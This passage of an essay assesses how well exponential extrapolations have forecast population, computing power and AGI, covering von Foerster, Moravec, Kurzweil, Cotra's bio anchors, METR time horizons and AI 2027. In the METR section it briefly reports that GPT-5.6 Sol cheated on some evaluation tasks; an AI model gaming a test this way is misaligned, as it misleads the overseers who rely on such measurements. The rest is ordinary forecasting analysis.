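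Past data seemed to give good reason to expect the curve to hold. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne, using the population data of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking errors showed that one curve had described the past well for a long time, but they did not guarantee that growth would follow it after 1960. The next table compares the curve with the years in which world population passed each billion.

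| Year | Actual population | Population on the 1960 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.8 billion |
| 2011 | 7 billion | 12 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 45 billion |

For three decades, the 1960 population forecast looked too low. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that it consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population dropped below the forecast curve around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

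The growth rate fell below the curve's much earlier than total population did. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. Population grew by about 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, faster than the curve's 1.7%, but by only 1.7% a year between 1974 and 1987, slower than the curve's 2.2%. Population was still above the curve in 1987 only because of the lead it had built up in the 1960s, so comparing growth rates instead of totals would already have shown that the forecast was failing.

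Von Foerster's extrapolation had a sound starting value and fit the past well, but it wrongly assumed that larger and more capable societies would go on having more children. As living standards rose, people had fewer children, and the global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. The mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says that von Foerster's picture was right just when it stopped being right, and that nobody knew this at the time.

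According to Birchenall, von Foerster mistook the conditions of one period for permanent ones. He points out that someone extending Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have predicted today's population by the year 1000. A trend's long record therefore doesn't guarantee that its next change is far off.

### Computers as fast as a brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion operations a second. Computing power per dollar had been growing about a thousandfold every 20 years. If that continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the threshold before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

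Both hardware forecasts came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that ran at just over 10 trillion operations a second for about $5 million. By 2017 Nvidia was selling a graphics card with that speed for $699. The forecasts' baseline and growth rate were good enough, but their threshold was wrong, since neither machine was anywhere near human intelligence.

In 1999 Moravec moved his date for human-level machines from 2010 to 2040. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold, but if computing power doubles every two years, that accounts for less than seven of the thirty added years. Most of the change must have had another cause, such as allowing time to work out how to program the machines.

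Kurzweil did worse on hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he began with $2,000 worth of neural-network chips that could do 2 billion calculations a second in 1997. He assumed that this speed would double every year, reaching his figure for the brain, 20 million billion, after 23 doublings in 2020. The leading consumer graphics card of 2020, which cost $1,500, did about 140 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training neural networks. That was more than 100 times too slow. Speed had doubled about every 17 months since 1997, and at that rate it would reach his figure around 2030.

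Kurzweil's date for human-level AI may hold up better than his date for hardware. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, by convincing people in a typed conversation that it was human, in 2029. In about 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Many forecasters now consider such dates plausible. Kurzweil had allowed nine years between fast enough hardware and human-level conversation, so the delay in hardware used up time he had set aside for software. If AGI does arrive in the late 2020s, his forecast will have been right partly because he allowed too much time for software, which offset his early date for hardware.

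A computer as fast as a brain can't do much until someone programs or trains it. Later forecasters therefore moved the threshold from the speed of the finished system to the computation needed to train it.

### Cotra's slow algorithms

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used several comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed to train human-level AI. She gave each comparison a weight and calculated when a developer would be able to afford enough computation. She measured this in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, so a method that halves the operations needed for the same result doubles effective compute. GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train.

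Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls that date no longer plausible but praises most of the reasoning behind it. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of this kind of model with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she did not account for developers being able to run each training job for longer. Her big mistake was to assume that training methods would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

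The 30% came mainly from one study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an early model, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers could not work directly on a system that nobody had built. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

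The crossing-date formula shows roughly how much the mistake mattered. Going from 10^23 to 10^36 operations means growing by a factor of 10^13, or about 43 doublings. Epoch's figures have effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, 3.6-fold from computing power and threefold from better methods. At that rate the wait from mid-2020 is

ln(10^13) / ln(10.7) = 12.6 years

which gives early 2033. If methods improve by only 30% a year, the wait is 19.4 years and the date is late 2039. The underestimate therefore accounts for about seven of the twenty years between 2033 and 2053. Much of the rest comes from Cotra's assumption that growth would slow, since spending on training can't outgrow the economy forever. That assumption has hardly been tested yet.

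Tom Davidson revised the calculation in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had published Cotra's report. He kept the same distribution for the amount of training AGI would need, but allowed for higher spending, for AI speeding up research, and for using large amounts of computing power to run trained AI systems. This moved the median ten years earlier, to 2043. In his report, software efficiency doubles about once a year, which is still slower than the yearly tripling Epoch found. Although he allowed for AI speeding up research, most of the progress that made his date look late happened before that had much effect.

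Crox could check the growth rates but not the threshold. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would have covered about 6 of the 13 factors of ten by 2026. If AGI needs far fewer than 10^36 training operations, even the 2033 estimate is too late, and if it needs far more, the 2050s could still be right.

### METR's trend after a year

METR's forecast is easier to check because it implies a time horizon for every date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Kwa and colleagues published a doubling time of seven months that March. At that rate, the best model would have had a horizon of about 3.6 hours by mid-March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated that month, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

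A doubling time of 104 days, based on the faster growth of 2024, gives about 13 hours for the same date, well within METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos. The recent rate therefore gave a good one-year forecast, unlike the long-run rate.

METR changed its task suite between the forecast and the Mythos measurement, but this explains only part of the forecast's error. GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% longer on the new suite than on the old one. If the new suite lengthened Mythos's horizon by the same proportion, the old suite would have given about 10 hours, still nearly three times the forecast. The lower end of the interval, reduced in the same way, would be 5.5 hours, which is also above the forecast.

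Preferring the slower rate was reasonable in March 2025. When Kwa and colleagues left out their shortest tasks, growth between 2023 and 2025 matched growth since 2019 to within 11%. The evidence for a faster trend came from only a few models.

The forecast date for a one-month horizon (167 hours), between late 2028 and early 2031, is still ahead but now looks late. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, so the horizon would reach one month by late 2028 even if it doubled only once every nine months or so. Starting from 8.5 hours, it would have to double every seven and a half months to reach one month by then.

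Nobody could have used METR's old tasks to determine for certain when AI crossed the one-month threshold, because all of them were much shorter than a month. If the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated count as successes, AI had already passed the threshold in June 2026, but if they count as failures, it was still far short. A forecast can therefore be hard to score even when its threshold is an exact number of hours.

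### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* used the same METR data as Kwa and colleagues' forecast but assumed that each doubling would be quicker than the last. In its scenario, by March 2027 AI systems succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that would take a skilled person years, and they can replace human programmers. Superhuman AI researchers follow in August.

The authors graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026. They judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. The scenario had AI agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75%.

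If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it predicts for March 2027 would happen about a year late, in March 2028. But a single percentage is a crude way to grade a forecast of accelerating growth, because most of the growth comes near the end. A small shortfall in the first year is only weak evidence of whether the later acceleration will happen.

The scenario's time horizon of two working years now looks out of reach by its deadline. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam showed in November 2026 was four hours. Getting from there to two working years would take ten doublings in about four months.

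The authors' forecasts have moved away from the scenario and back. In December 2025, their new model moved their central date for full coding automation from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of that change came from how they modelled AI's contribution to research, and little came from new data. In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, they said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, as it does in the scenario. This new forecast does not improve the old one's record. Its main evidence is that AI research has sped up, as the scenario predicted, but this evidence comes largely from one company.

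### A broader test of exponential forecasts

Six forecasts are too few to judge a method. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested exponential extrapolation on a much larger sample, using cost and production data for 62 technologies. It compared six formulas for predicting costs by fitting them to the early part of each technology's record and measuring the errors in their predictions of later costs.

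Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. Assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year was nearly as accurate. The two methods gave similar results because production tended to grow exponentially.

This is good evidence that an exponential can predict technology better than its simplicity suggests. But the error in the logarithm of cost grew more than in proportion to the length of the forecast, with its square root rising roughly in a straight line. Farmer and Lafond later turned results of this kind into the error formula for random walks.

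The test supports only part of an AGI forecast. Nagy and colleagues predicted the cost of a known product at a given date, so they did not have to decide what cost would amount to a breakthrough. Moravec's hardware forecast would have done well in their test, which would not have covered his forecast of intelligence. The technologies they studied also had long records of cost and production. Technologies that stalled early and disappeared are less likely to have such records, so the errors for a new technology are probably larger.

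### Why AGI dates are hard to score

We can't estimate how often the method works by counting hits and misses among well-known forecasts, because they aren't a random sample. Von Foerster's is famous because it predicted the end of the world on a specific day. Kurzweil's gets attention because AI is booming and his date, 2029, is close, while few people look up forecasters who gave the same date for something that never happened. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data is memorable because new models exceeded it within months.

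The recent cases are not independent either, because Cotra, METR and the AI Futures Project all made their forecasts during the same boom, and *AI 2027* relied on METR's data. If one unexpected source of progress made both Cotra's and METR's rates too slow, their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The forecasts from the 2020s used growth rates that were too slow in two cases and too fast in *AI 2027*, and Moravec's main problem was his threshold. These errors are not a good reason to assume that extrapolated dates are generally too late and shift every new one earlier.

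Forecasts of AGI itself are also hard to judge, because until AGI exists, the only dates anyone can score are those that were too early. Suppose that in 2000 a hundred forecasters each chose a different year between 2001 and 2100. By the end of 2026, 26 of them would have been proved wrong and none proved right. This record would look terrible whatever method they had used, since AGI has not arrived. If it then arrived in 2030, the 70 who had chosen later years would all be proved wrong at once.

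Probabilistic forecasts are even harder to score one at a time. Cotra's median in the early 2050s meant she thought AGI was about as likely to arrive before then as after. An arrival in 2033 would count heavily against her forecast only if she had thought such an early date very unlikely. Forecasters also revise their estimates, as Cotra did in 2022 when she moved her median to 2040, so anyone scoring a forecast fairly has to specify which version they mean.

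Researchers can still check a forecast's intermediate steps, such as how fast training methods improved, as Crox did, or how long a task AI could complete in a given month. These checks can expose a bad growth rate years before the forecast date. For example, the AI Futures Project had thought it very unlikely that a speed-up as large as the one METR reported at Anthropic would happen by November 2026. If METR is right, that forecast was badly wrong.

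Checking whether growth has followed the forecast does not test whether the chosen threshold is enough for AGI. In 2003, a careful assessment would have found Moravec's hardware forecast largely accurate, but human-level AI did not arrive by 2010.
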